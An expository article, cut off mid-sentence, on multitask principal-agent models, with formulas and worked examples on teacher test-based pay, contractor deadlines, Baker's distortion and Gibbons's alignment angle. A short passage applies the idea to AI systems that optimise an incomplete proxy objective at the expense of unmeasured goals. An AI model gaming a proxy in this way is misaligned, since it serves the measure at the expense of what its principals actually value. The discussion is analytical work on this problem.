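# Multitask principal-agent models: distorted performance measures and incomplete proxies

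## When a measure stands in for a goal

Multitask principal-agent models are mathematical models, most of them from economics, of a common arrangement in which one party rewards another for work that has several parts but can measure only some of them. The *principal* is the party whose goal the work should serve, such as an employer or a school board. The *agent* does the work, and may be a worker, a firm or, in the newest versions, an AI system. The principal usually cannot observe the agent's effort, so it rewards something it can measure instead. Economists use the models to work out where the agent's effort goes, how much of it serves the principal, and how strong the reward should be.

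The usual example is a schoolteacher. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) took it from a current dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Critics expected teachers to do less to encourage curiosity and creative thinking and to improve pupils' speaking and writing, because the tests covered only narrowly defined basic skills. The critics preferred a fixed wage with no incentive scheme.

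Here the school board is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The board wants children to be well educated, which includes being curious and writing clearly. This is the *true value*, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *performance measure* is the test score, which the board rewards in place of true value. *Incentive strength* is how much the teacher's pay rises for each extra point, so a fixed wage has an incentive strength of zero. *First best* is the outcome the board would get if it could reward true value directly and without error. No real school board achieves this, but the models use it as a benchmark.

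A test score can be a poor guide for two unrelated reasons, noise and distortion. *Noise* is movement in the score when the teacher has done nothing different, as when a class catches flu in exam week or draws an easy paper. *Distortion* is a mismatch between effort's effect on the score and its effect on true value. For example, an hour on essay writing may help the child a great deal without raising the score. Averaging over more classes and years removes most of the noise but does not reduce the distortion.

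### The one-task theory and the puzzle of fixed wages

In the older theory, the agent had a single task, which economists called effort, so distortion could not arise. The theory dealt with a trade-off between motivation and risk. Without some reward for results, the teacher does the minimum. But results depend partly on luck, so rewarding them makes the teacher's income uncertain, and the board must offer higher pay to a teacher who dislikes uncertainty.

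Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the simplest version. The score is x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is noise with variance σ². The board pays a fixed amount β plus α for each point, so α is the incentive strength. To the teacher, this uncertain income, less the cost of the effort, is worth the same as a certain sum of

αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

where c(e) is the cost of effort in money and r measures the teacher's dislike of risk. The last term is the price of the risk. The teacher adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which happens where c′(e) = α. Since β can divide the gains between the two sides in any way, the board does best to choose the α that makes the joint gain as large as possible. If each unit of effort is worth one dollar to the board, that is

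α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where c″ is the rate at which extra effort gets more costly. Noisier scores, or a more cautious teacher, call for a weaker incentive.

Suppose c(e) = e²/2, so that c″ = 1 and the teacher supplies effort equal to α. If the test has no noise, α* is 1, effort is 1 and the joint gain is 1 − ½ = 0.5, which is first best. If instead rσ² = 3, the best incentive strength, α*, falls to ¼, effort falls to ¼, and the joint gain is 0.125. If the board ignored the noise and kept α at 1, the teacher would work at the first-best level, but the board would have to add 1.5 to the fixed pay to cover the risk, and the joint gain would be −1. That is worse than offering no incentive, which in this model produces no effort and a gain of zero.

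Even the one-task theory, then, has a way for incentives to do harm. A board that knows how noisy its test is can avoid the harm by turning α down. What it never has reason to do, on this formula, is turn α down to exactly zero, because 1/(1 + rσ²c″) is positive however large the noise. (There is an exception. If even the first bit of effort is unpleasant, the smallest useful incentive already carries a lump of risk, and the lump can outweigh the benefit.)

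Most employees are on fixed pay, Holmström noted in 2016, and firms use pay-for-performance sparingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom counted the scarcity of explicit incentives in real contracts among the "most puzzling and troubling failures" of incentive models. Risk does not easily explain some of their examples. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and so kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar of sales. The manager of a company-owned store, who sold the same food in a similar building, typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Similarly, a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a flat salary.

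Direct tests of the trade-off between risk and incentives have not supported the theory well either. The standard test looks for weaker incentive pay in more uncertain settings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) concluded that the data did not show this convincingly and, for a range of occupations, suggested the reverse. The logic of the trade-off still holds, but these results make risk a weak explanation for why a whole profession like teaching is on salary.

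The one-task theory also includes Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle, under which an additional signal is worth using in a contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. Test scores carry some information about teaching, so by this principle they belong in the teacher's contract, with a small weight if they are noisy. Critics of test-based pay wanted a weight of zero, which would have been wrong if teachers had only one task.

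### Two routes from effort

The critics' point becomes clear once the teacher has more than one task. The teacher's effort affects the score and the child's education separately, and the score has no direct effect on the education. The two move together only because the same hours of teaching affect both, and how closely they move together depends on how teachers divide those hours among tasks.

Two hypothetical teachers prepare lessons, one for 20 hours a week and the other for 40. Both spend half their time on basic skills and half on writing and discussion. An hour on basic skills adds one point to the test score and one unit of true value. An hour on writing and discussion adds nothing to the score and two units of true value. The first teacher gets a score of 10 and a true value of 30, and the second gets 20 and 60. True value is three times the score in both classrooms, so a researcher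 who compared them would correctly report that the score is an excellent guide to true value.

Then the board starts to pay by the point, and both teachers move all their hours to basic skills. The scores double, to 20 and 40. Using the old ratio, the board would infer true values of 60 and 120, but the actual values are 20 and 40, a third lower than before the scheme. If only the first teacher responds to the money, the scores also become misleading for comparing the two, because both teachers now score 20 although the second class has learned three times as much as the first. The researcher calculated the old ratio correctly, but it applied only to the way the teachers divided their week before the scheme.

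This is why a measure's past correlation with a goal is weak evidence that it will still track the goal once people are rewarded for it. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, concludes that one assessment system can hardly be used both to rate teachers and to measure what pupils have achieved, since teachers with money at stake have a reason to coach for the particular test.

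Cheating is the limiting case, in which effort changes the measure but not true value. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to students in her geography classes to improve her own rating. An investigation of Atlanta's public schools later found cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015. Holmström, who recounts the Atlanta case, thinks cheating is a smaller problem than teaching to the test, which is legal but comes at the expense of social and other skills that are hard to measure.

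### From Kerr's folly to a formal model

Complaints about rewarding a stand-in for the goal are older than the mathematical models of the problem. The management scholar Steven Kerr published a short article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, in 1975, and its title became a catchphrase. The updated reprint (Kerr, 1995) starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The folly is in setting those rewards and then expecting some other behaviour.

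Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed Kerr's charge of folly. They argued that organisations, including those Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a sophisticated one may reward A on purpose while still hoping for B. This argument has some merit, but it holds only where something other than the reward, such as professional conscience, keeps B going, and where the reward for A does not crowd that out. Whether it does depends on how the agent's tasks interact, which neither Kerr nor Boettger and Greer modelled. Holmström similarly complains that Kerr's article is "rather thin on suggestions" for other ways to motivate people.

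The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, first explained why a pay rule might reasonably be a straight line, meaning a fixed sum plus a constant amount per unit, as in the teacher's contract above. A salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target will hold back orders for next month once the target is safe or out of reach. Under a straight-line commission, the next sale is always worth the same, so the salesperson gains nothing by shifting it. The straight line also made the mathematics simple enough to handle several tasks at once.

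The 1991 article took that step and reached a conclusion that the one-task theory could not. When a measurable task competes with another for the same attention, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. So the critics could be right about the teacher, but only to the extent that drilling basic skills takes time and attention away from the rest of teaching. Where the two support each other, the argument favors incentive pay.

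George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002 address the other half of the problem, the mismatch between measure and value. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes any performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and the risk it puts on the agent. Distortion is a problem even with a risk-neutral agent. In the one-task theory, a principal can reach first best with such an agent by selling the agent the whole output for a fixed fee. This requires an output that the parties can observe and transfer, so a school can't do it with the lifetime value of the education a teacher provides.

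In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the idea to artificial intelligence. In their model, the agent is a system that optimises a stated objective, the *proxy*, which leaves out some things its human principal cares about.

### Waste and harm

Rewarding an incomplete measure always falls short of first best, but so does every real contract. The more important comparison for the school board is with a fixed wage. In the one-task model above, a fixed wage produces nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assumed that people take some pleasure in work up to a point and need incentives only for work beyond it. A teacher on a fixed wage therefore already teaches, and teaches writing and curiosity too if the board asks for them, so an incentive scheme can reduce teaching that the board would otherwise get.

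Suppose pay by the point leads the teacher to work ten extra hours a week, and half of them go into coaching pupils on the format of the exam. The board wastes money on those five hours but may still gain overall from the other five, although a strong enough incentive can make the worthless hours cost more than the useful ones are worth. Suppose instead that the teacher works no longer than before and takes the time for drilling from writing. In the two-teacher example, this switch reduced what the pupils learned by a third. If an hour of basic skills had been worth two units and an hour of writing one, the same switch would have raised true value by a third.

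A performance measure that serves the principal well can also become harmful as the principal pushes harder on it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and Holmström describes this business as growing and highly profitable for years. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers began to open accounts without customers' knowledge. Those accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees and eventually the chief executive lost their jobs or resigned. In Holmström's judgement, the damage to the bank's reputation cost more than all of this.

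The question for both the theory and the evidence from schools, firms and AI systems is when optimising an incomplete measure only wastes some effort and when it leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. For an AI system, doing nothing means leaving the world as it was before the system began to optimise.

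## How paying for one task draws effort from another

Whether a bonus on test scores damages teaching or only wastes the school board's money depends on how it changes the time teachers spend on work the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model provides a way to calculate this effect. It keeps the linear pay, noisy performance measures and risk-averse agent of the one-task model, but represents effort with a separate number for each task.

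### The model with several tasks

The agent chooses a list of efforts, t = (t₁, …, tₙ). For the teacher, t₁ can stand for time on basic skills and t₂ for time on writing and discussion. The work costs the teacher C(t), a private cost in money terms that covers tiredness and lost evenings and can be negative if the teacher enjoys the work. It is worth B(t) to the board, which is true value. It also produces a list of signals,

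x = μ(t) + ε

where μ(t) is the average result of the teacher's effort and ε is normally distributed noise, whose variances and covariances make up the matrix Σ. The board sees only x. It pays a fixed sum β plus a rate for each signal, and α is the list of rates.

As before, the teacher values uncertain pay at its average less a charge for risk. This sum, the teacher's *certainty equivalent*, is

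αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

Here αᵀμ(t) is each rate times its average signal, added up, and αᵀΣα is the variance of the pay. The board gets B(t) less the average pay. Adding the two sides together gives the joint surplus,

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

The average pay cancels out, as it did with one task. The board chooses the rates that maximize the joint surplus, knowing that the teacher will respond to any rates by choosing the week that suits the teacher best.

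The signals may not include true value, so a conflict can remain even if the teacher does not mind risk. If instead the teacher's own satisfaction from every possible week equaled that week's value to the board (B = −C), rates of zero would achieve the first best.

Suppose each task has its own signal, so that xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ. The teacher adds time to each task until a little more costs exactly what it pays:

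αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i. This holds for every task that the teacher does at all. The marginal cost of one task can depend on time spent on another, and C₁₂ measures by how much. If drilling spelling leaves the teacher with less energy for discussion, C₁₂ is positive and the tasks are substitutes. If it makes discussion easier to run, C₁₂ is negative and they are complements.

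A little more of task i brings the board Bᵢ and costs the teacher Cᵢ, which equals αᵢ. To get it, the board has to change the rate on every task j by Cᵢⱼ, and this changes the risk in the teacher's pay. Balancing gains against costs for all tasks at once gives the optimal rates:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

I is the identity matrix, [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of cost interactions, and B′ is the vector of marginal values B₁, …, Bₙ. If the tasks do not interact and their noise is independent, the formula separates into αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ), the one-task formula applied to each task separately.

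### A poor measure of one task weakens the pay on another

Take a teacher with the cost function

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 2t₁ − 2t₂

The product term makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. The last two terms are the pleasure of teaching, which leads the teacher to do 4/3 units of each task on a fixed wage. A unit of either task is worth 1 to the board.

If the board had perfect measures of both tasks, it would pay a rate of 1 on each, and the teacher would do the first-best 2 units of each. Now suppose the measure of basic skills is still perfect but the measure of writing is noisy, perhaps because it is one examiner's opinion of a few essays. With rσ₂² = 1, the best rate on writing is 0.5, and the best rate on basic skills falls to 0.75. With rσ₂² = 3, the rates are 0.25 and 0.625. As the noise grows without limit, the rate on writing goes to zero and the rate on basic skills goes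 to 0.5, even though the measure of basic skills has not changed.

Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture why a principal might pay less than full value for a well-measured task. If the rate is only slightly below full value, the principal loses almost nothing on that task. But the agent gives up less pay by working on the other task, so the principal can get the same effort on the other task with a weaker incentive, which exposes the agent to less risk. A principal can therefore encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it.

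If nothing measures writing, only the second route is open. The teacher is paid nothing for writing and does it until a little more would bring no further pleasure, so C₂ = 0. An extra unit of basic skills raises the marginal cost of writing by C₁₂, and the teacher cuts writing by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring it back to zero. When the board buys a unit of basic skills it therefore gains B₁ and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. To buy that unit it must raise the rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which adds risk. The best rate is

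α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is what a unit of basic skills is worth after the loss of writing. The denominator is the old charge for risk.

In the example, a rate of α on basic skills leads the teacher to choose

t₁ = (4/3)(1 + α) and t₂ = 4/3 − (2/3)α

so for every two units of basic skills that the board gains, it loses one of writing. Without risk, the best rate is B₁ − B₂/2. The table keeps B₁ at 1 and varies the value of writing. Its last two columns show what happens if the board ignores writing and pays the full value of basic skills, as the one-task theory would recommend when there is no noise.

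| Value of a unit of writing (B₂) | Best rate | Basic skills at best rate | Writing at best rate | Change in true value at a rate of 1, against a fixed wage | Change in joint surplus at a rate of 1, against a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −1.33 |

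At B₂ = 1, a rate of 1 makes the teacher work harder and the pupils learn more, but the extra learning is worth only as much as the extra work costs. At B₂ = 2, the pupils learn no more than before, so the extra work is wasted. At B₂ = 3, they learn less, even though the measure is equally accurate in all four rows.

The negative rate in the last row means the board would like to charge the teacher for good scores, to shift the teacher's time towards writing. This can't work if the teacher can lower the scores without effort, for example by telling pupils to leave questions blank. The best usable rate is then zero, even if the scores perfectly measure a task the board values.

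With B₂ = 1, competition between the tasks halves the best rate to 0.5. Noise lowers it further, to about 0.29 when rσ₁² = 1.

### Why interactions in the value of the work do not count

The formula for the best rates includes the interactions between tasks in C but not those in B. Interactions in B matter to the board, but they don't change the teacher's pay or the private cost of the work, which are what the teacher responds to. A common defence of paying for test scores relies on an interaction in B, since it holds that basic skills are the foundation for everything else and that a child who cannot spell will not write good essays.

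Interactions in B have an indirect effect, because the marginal values B₁ and B₂ depend on how much of each task the teacher does. This effect may weaken the case for test-based pay. Suppose the cost function is the same but true value is the product t₁t₂, so that each task is worthless without the other. On a fixed wage, a further unit of either task is worth 4/3. If those values were constant, the best rate would be 2/3. With the product it is 2/7, or about 0.29, because every shift towards basic skills makes the lost writing more valuable. The more the tasks depend on each other, the more the board loses when a teacher neglects one of them.

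Interactions in the teacher's cost are a different matter. If preparing a grammar lesson leaves the teacher with material for the next discussion, the tasks are complements, and the advice reverses. Change the cost function to

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂ − (2/3)t₁ − (2/3)t₂

The teacher still does 4/3 units of each task on a fixed wage, but now paying a rate of α on basic skills also raises writing, to t₂ = 4/3 + (2/3)α. Without risk, the best rate is B₁ + B₂/2, which is 1.5 when both tasks are worth 1, so the board should pay more for basic skills than they are worth in themselves. The harder writing is to measure, the more the board should rely on the test.

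The sign of C₁₂ therefore determines whether a missing measure is a reason for weaker or stronger incentives. That sign depends on the job and cannot be derived from the theory. It probably also varies with workload. One kind of preparation may help with another when a teacher has free afternoons, but when the week is full, the time for one has to come from the other.

### When a fixed wage is best

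In the worked example a fixed wage was best only when B₂ happened to equal 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which it is always best. Their case is a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, and cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. They make three assumptions:

- The tasks are perfect substitutes. The contractor's cost depends only on total time, C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour is an hour whatever it goes on.
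- The unmeasured task is essential. If t₂ is zero the job is worth nothing, however punctual it is.
- The contractor does some work unpaid. Marginal cost is below zero up to some total t̄ and reaches zero there, so a contractor on a fixed wage works t̄ hours.

Under these assumptions the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. The proof compares positive, zero and negative rates on punctuality.

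When the rate is zero, the contractor works t̄ hours and does not care how they are split between the tasks, so the homeowner can ask for the best split. The job has positive value, and the cost of the hours, C(t̄), is as low as it can be.

Any positive rate for punctuality rewards hours spent on punctuality but not equally tiring hours spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on punctuality. The value of the job falls to zero, while the cost is at least C(t̄), plus a possible charge for risk.

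With a negative rate, the contractor avoids the measured task and spends at most t̄ hours on care. The homeowner could have asked the contractor to spend all t̄ hours on care under the fixed wage, so a negative rate is no improvement.

Even a small rate on punctuality can draw all the contractor's time away from care. Suppose C = ½(t₁ + t₂ − 2)², so that t̄ is 2, and the value of the job is t₁t₂. On a fixed wage the contractor spends one unit of time on each task and the joint surplus is 1. A rate of only 0.1 on punctuality raises total time to 2.1, but none of it goes to care, and the surplus falls to −0.005. In this model, any positive rate on punctuality alone yields a lower surplus than a fixed wage.

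Holmström and Milgrom use this effect to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely have a clause on timely completion, although delays are frequent and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often have one, which they attribute to commercial construction being more standardised, so that the buyer can specify and check quality. They admit that the reason may instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, and every change would void the clause. They also observe that manufacturers seldom use piece rates and tend to monitor quality closely when they do. Holmström suspects that the same mechanism contributed to the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easier to measure than prompt repair of a backup system.

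### What the result depends on

Each of the three assumptions matters. If the tasks are not perfect substitutes, paying for one draws effort from the other gradually. The teacher in the previous example, where C₁₂ = ½ and the true value is t₁t₂, should get a rate of 0.29, even though writing is as essential to the teacher's job as care is to the remodelling job.

Suppose next that the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential. The contractor's cost function is unchanged, an hour of punctuality is worth 1, and an hour of care is worth B₂. A contractor on a fixed wage can spend both hours on care, which is worth 2B₂. With a rate of 1 on punctuality, the contractor works 3 hours, all on punctuality, at a cost of 0.5, so the surplus is 2.5. The homeowner is therefore better off with the incentive as long as B₂ is below 1.25, even though it drives out all of the care, because the rate also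 buys more work. Proposition 1 of the article thus depends heavily on the assumption that a punctual job without care is worth nothing.

The assumption about unpaid work is the easiest to overlook. In the one-task theory, the best rate depends only on how the agent responds to a change in pay, so it makes no difference how much the agent would do without pay. In the multitask model, the amount of unpaid work can determine the best rate. Without the pleasure terms, the teacher's cost function is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, and a teacher on a fixed wage does nothing. Paying for basic skills then draws no effort away from writing, because the teacher wasn't doing any. Without risk, the best rate is 1 whatever writing is worth, as if the board had only one task in mind. At B₂ = 3, the best rate rises from −0.5 to 1.

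The argument for a fixed wage depends on the claim that people on a fixed wage do the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom base this claim on the pleasure of work. Holmström's lecture adds another motive, the wish to impress present and future employers, which he thinks can be strong enough to replace bonuses altogether. But like a bonus, this motive draws effort toward some results over others, because some are more visible. A salaried teacher whose head reads the test scores every summer has a reason to favour the test even if the board sets α to zero.

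The contractor example also depends on all hours being equally tiring, so that a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to divide them as the homeowner wishes. If the contractor found careful finishing even slightly more tedious than the rest of the job, the fixed wage would produce no care either, unless the homeowner could see what the contractor was doing. The example of the teacher with C₁₂ = ½ is more reliable because that teacher prefers to do some of both tasks.

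### Whether pay has to be a straight line

The rates above assume that pay is linear in measured performance, which is hard to justify when the agent chooses effort only once. The economist James Mirrlees showed that if noise is normally distributed, a principal can get as close as it likes to first best with a flat wage and a very harsh penalty for an extremely bad result. Such a result is overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked, so the principal can set the threshold low enough that an agent who works hard almost never suffers the penalty. Nobody writes contracts like this, but in the model they do better than any linear contract.

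Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 paper avoids the problem by letting the agent choose effort repeatedly over a period while watching results accumulate. Effort sets the average rate at which results grow, and noise makes that growth uneven. The agent could exploit a complicated pay rule by adjusting effort as results come in, as a salesperson with a monthly target does. The best contract asks for constant effort and makes pay linear in the final total. A principal limited to linear contracts would choose the same one if the agent chose effort only once, so the two simplifications in the 1991 model, a single choice of effort and linear pay, offset each other exactly.

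The result requires that the agent's dislike of risk not change with wealth, that the cost of effort act like a money expense, and that the job be the same at every moment. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, for work such as piece-rate production or selling on commission, and they acknowledged stretching it beyond that. Applying it to a teacher whose pupils sit one summer exam is a considerable stretch, since there is no running total to watch.

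Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, also found that most of the 1987 results concern pay that is linear in the number of times each kind of outcome occurs, rather than in profit. Over two periods, such a rule could pay one amount for a profit of 1 in each period and a different amount for a profit of 0 followed by 2, although total profit is the same. To get pay that is linear in total profit with separate periods, they had to assume that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy some profit unnoticed. Even then, linear pay is only approximately best, and the approximation is good when the periods are short. Later work that Holmström describes instead defends linear contracts as the ones that guarantee a minimum return to a principal who knows little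 about what the agent can do.

The formulas for the best rates depend on all this, but the case for a fixed wage does not. Under the assumptions of the remodelling example, the contractor's pay does not depend on care. Under any pay rule, linear or not, the contractor will therefore spend time on care only if an extra hour of work is no burden, which happens only when total time is t̄. So every contract that produces any care produces t̄ hours in total, and the homeowner can get those hours, divided in the best way, for a fixed wage, without compensating the contractor for risk. A bonus for hitting a deadline can do no better.

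### The missing link between risk and weak incentives

Because of its denominator, the two-task formula implies, like the one-task theory, that more noise means weaker incentives. This prediction is poorly supported. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* lists eleven studies of executives, of which three found the predicted negative link, three found a positive one and five found none. All three studies of sharecroppers (farmers who pay their rent as a share of the crop) found that they kept a larger share where returns were more uncertain. Of five studies of firms that choose between franchising stores and owning them, three found more franchising in riskier settings and two found no link.

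Prendergast argues that uncertainty also affects how much the principal leaves to the agent. A construction company that knows how to do business in Canada tells its project manager there what to do, checks that it gets done and pays a salary. The same company knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties the pay to the project's profit. In the simplest version of the model, the agent can do one of two activities, and only the agent knows which has the higher return. The returns are independent random draws with standard deviation σ, so letting the agent choose raises the expected return by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Delegation with pay for output becomes worthwhile once σ is large enough for this gain to cover the extra cost of measuring output, so incentives rise with uncertainty.

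Prendergast also argues that pay for results can be more useful in complex jobs, because it is harder to tell people in those jobs what to do. Economists had concluded from the multitask model that incentive pay should be rarer in complex jobs, because they have more unmeasured parts. Prendergast's argument requires a measure that covers the results as a whole. A franchisee's profit comes close to being such a measure, unlike a pupil's score in basic skills.

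The criticism may not apply where uncertainty makes the measure easier to manipulate. Prendergast shows that the positive link between uncertainty and incentives can reverse there, and gives the example of surgeons whose reward depends on how many patients die. A surgeon can improve the figure by refusing risky patients. Colleagues would notice this with routine operations such as appendectomies, but perhaps not with experimental ones. In such jobs, more uncertainty can again go with weaker incentives, because of the multitask problem rather than the agent's dislike of risk.

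The tasks compete in the numerator of the formula, which does not involve risk. A board that accepted all of Prendergast's evidence and set r to zero would still pay 0.5 for basic skills in the worked example with B₂ = 1, and nothing with B₂ = 2. Setting r to zero would only remove the further fall from 0.5 to 0.29 when B₂ = 1.

A study by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein bears on both halves of the formula. It examined why electronics firms use their own salespeople in some places and independent agents in others. The independent agents worked entirely on commission, while the employees earned fixed wages. Prendergast counts the study as showing no link between risk and this choice. But Holmström reports that it found firms favoured employees where performance was hard to evaluate and where work other than selling was important. Performance is hard to evaluate partly because of noise,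 so the first finding could support either half. The one-task theory doesn't account for the second, but the multitask model predicts it if the other work competes with selling for a salesperson's time.

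## How to measure the distortion in a performance measure

In the two-task examples, the test score responded only to basic skills. Most real measures respond to several things, in proportions that differ from what the principal wants. George Baker's papers show how to calculate the principal's loss from this mismatch. His 1992 article assumes a risk-neutral agent, so any shortfall from first best comes from distortion alone.

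### Effort in the wrong weeks

The agent in the 1992 model has only one kind of effort, but learns something before acting that the principal never sees. Suppose a school board sees only test scores, while a teacher finds out each week what the class is struggling with and then decides how many extra hours to work. An extra hour would help the pupils a great deal in some weeks and not at all in others. It may also raise the test scores a lot or not at all, depending on whether the exam covers that week's difficulty.

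Let v be the marginal effect of an extra hour on true value in a given week, and p its marginal effect on the score. Both vary from week to week, in units that make each average 1. Working e extra hours costs the teacher ½e², and the board pays b per point, so b is the incentive strength. An hour earns the teacher bp, and the teacher works until the next hour costs that much, which gives e = bp. Averaged over all weeks, the joint surplus is

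bE[vp] − ½b²E[p²]

where E stands for the average. The best rate is therefore E[vp]/E[p²]. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so if ρ is the correlation between v and p, and σV and σP are their standard deviations,

b* = (ρσVσP + 1) / (σP² + 1)

For example, let v and p each be 2 in half the weeks and 0 in the other half, so that both have a standard deviation of 1. If the exam covers exactly the difficulties that are worth fixing, ρ is 1 and b* is 1. The teacher puts in two extra hours in the weeks when they matter and none in the others, which is first best, and the average surplus is 1. If exam coverage is unrelated to what is worth fixing, ρ is 0 and b* is 0.5. The teacher puts in one extra hour whenever the topic is on the exam, half of those hours achieve nothing, and the average surplus is 0.25. Keeping the rate at 1 would reduce the surplus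 to 0, because the loss from the useless hours would cancel the net gain from the useful ones. If the exam covers only difficulties that are not worth fixing, ρ is −1 and the best rate is 0.

The standard deviations matter as well as the correlation. When they are 0.1, the board gets 96% of first best even when ρ is −1, because an hour is worth about the same in every week and it hardly matters which weeks the teacher chooses. When they are 2 and ρ is −1, the best rate is −0.6, which means the board would like to charge the teacher for points.

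The teacher's private knowledge can help or hurt the board. A teacher who could not tell the weeks apart would work the same hours in all of them, and the surplus at a rate of 1 would be 0.5. Private knowledge doubles that surplus when ρ is 1 and halves it when ρ is 0. If the board can count extra hours, it can also get the 0.5 by paying for hours instead of points. In this example, paying for points is better only if ρ is above about 0.41. According to *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006), the choice between paying for inputs and paying for outputs is one of the puzzles Baker thought distortion could explain.

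A recent working paper, *Misaligned Agents* (2026), applies the same logic to a manager who divides resources between a well-measured and a poorly measured use. Strong incentives make the manager respond more to private information, but also lead the manager to shift resources toward the use where the measure is easy to raise. Paying more for the poorly measured use would only increase gaming. The paper's main result is that a firm can reduce the distortion by choosing the right manager.

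### The angle between measure and value

In the 2002 version, the agent divides effort among tasks instead of weeks. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out with two tasks. Let a₁ be effort on basic skills and a₂ effort on writing, each counted from what the teacher would do on a fixed wage, so that a negative number means less than that. Then

true value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

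score = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

and the effort costs the teacher ½a₁² + ½a₂². The list f = (f₁, f₂) holds the marginal effects of effort on true value, and g = (g₁, g₂) holds its marginal effects on the score. Each list is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow from the origin. Distortion is then a difference in direction between the two arrows.

At a rate of b, the teacher chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so effort always points in the direction of g, and the rate only determines how far it goes. The joint surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g| is the length of g. The best rate is

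b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. Gibbons calls the two parts scaling and alignment. Scaling is only a matter of units. If the exam board marks out of 1,000 instead of 100, |g| is ten times as large, the best rate falls to a tenth, and the teacher does exactly what he or she did before. Alignment limits what the board can achieve at any rate.

At the best rate, the surplus is ½(f·g)²/|g|². In first best the teacher's effort would equal f, and the surplus would be ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the share of first best that the measure can deliver:

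share = (f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Baker measured alignment by the cosine. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, prefers the squared cosine because it translates directly into surplus.

Suppose a unit of either task is worth 1, so that f = (1, 1) and the first-best surplus is 1. If the score responds only to basic skills, g is (1, 0) and the angle is 45 degrees. The best rate is 1, and the teacher adds one unit of basic skills and no writing. The surplus is then 0.5, half the first-best level.

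Let g be (3, −1), so that teaching writing lowers the score, perhaps because pupils who have learned to choose their words carefully run out of time. The angle is about 63 degrees and the best rate is 0.2. The teacher adds 0.6 units of basic skills and cuts writing by 0.2. True value rises by 0.4 at a cost of 0.2, which leaves 20% of first best. This assumes that the teacher taught some writing on the fixed wage. If not, there would be none to cut, and the most the board could get would go back up to 50% of first best.

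The angle also shows whether incentive pay raises or lowers true value. Effort changes true value by b(f·g), so if the angle is below 90 degrees, a higher rate always produces more true value. The board can still lose, because the induced effort costs more than it brings in once b passes twice the best rate. With g = (3, −1), that threshold is 0.4, and at a rate of 1 the surplus is −3. At exactly 90 degrees all the induced effort is wasted, and beyond 90 degrees any positive rate lowers true value. Because true value changes linearly with b, the model cannot produce a measure that raises true value at low rates and lowers it at high ones. That requires diminishing returns or some other nonlinearity.

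Baker's 1992 formula contains the same cosine. Extra hours in each kind of week can count as a separate task. When ρ was 0 there were four equally common kinds of week, with f = (2, 2, 0, 0) and g = (2, 0, 2, 0). Their cosine is ½ and its square is ¼, the share found above. In general,

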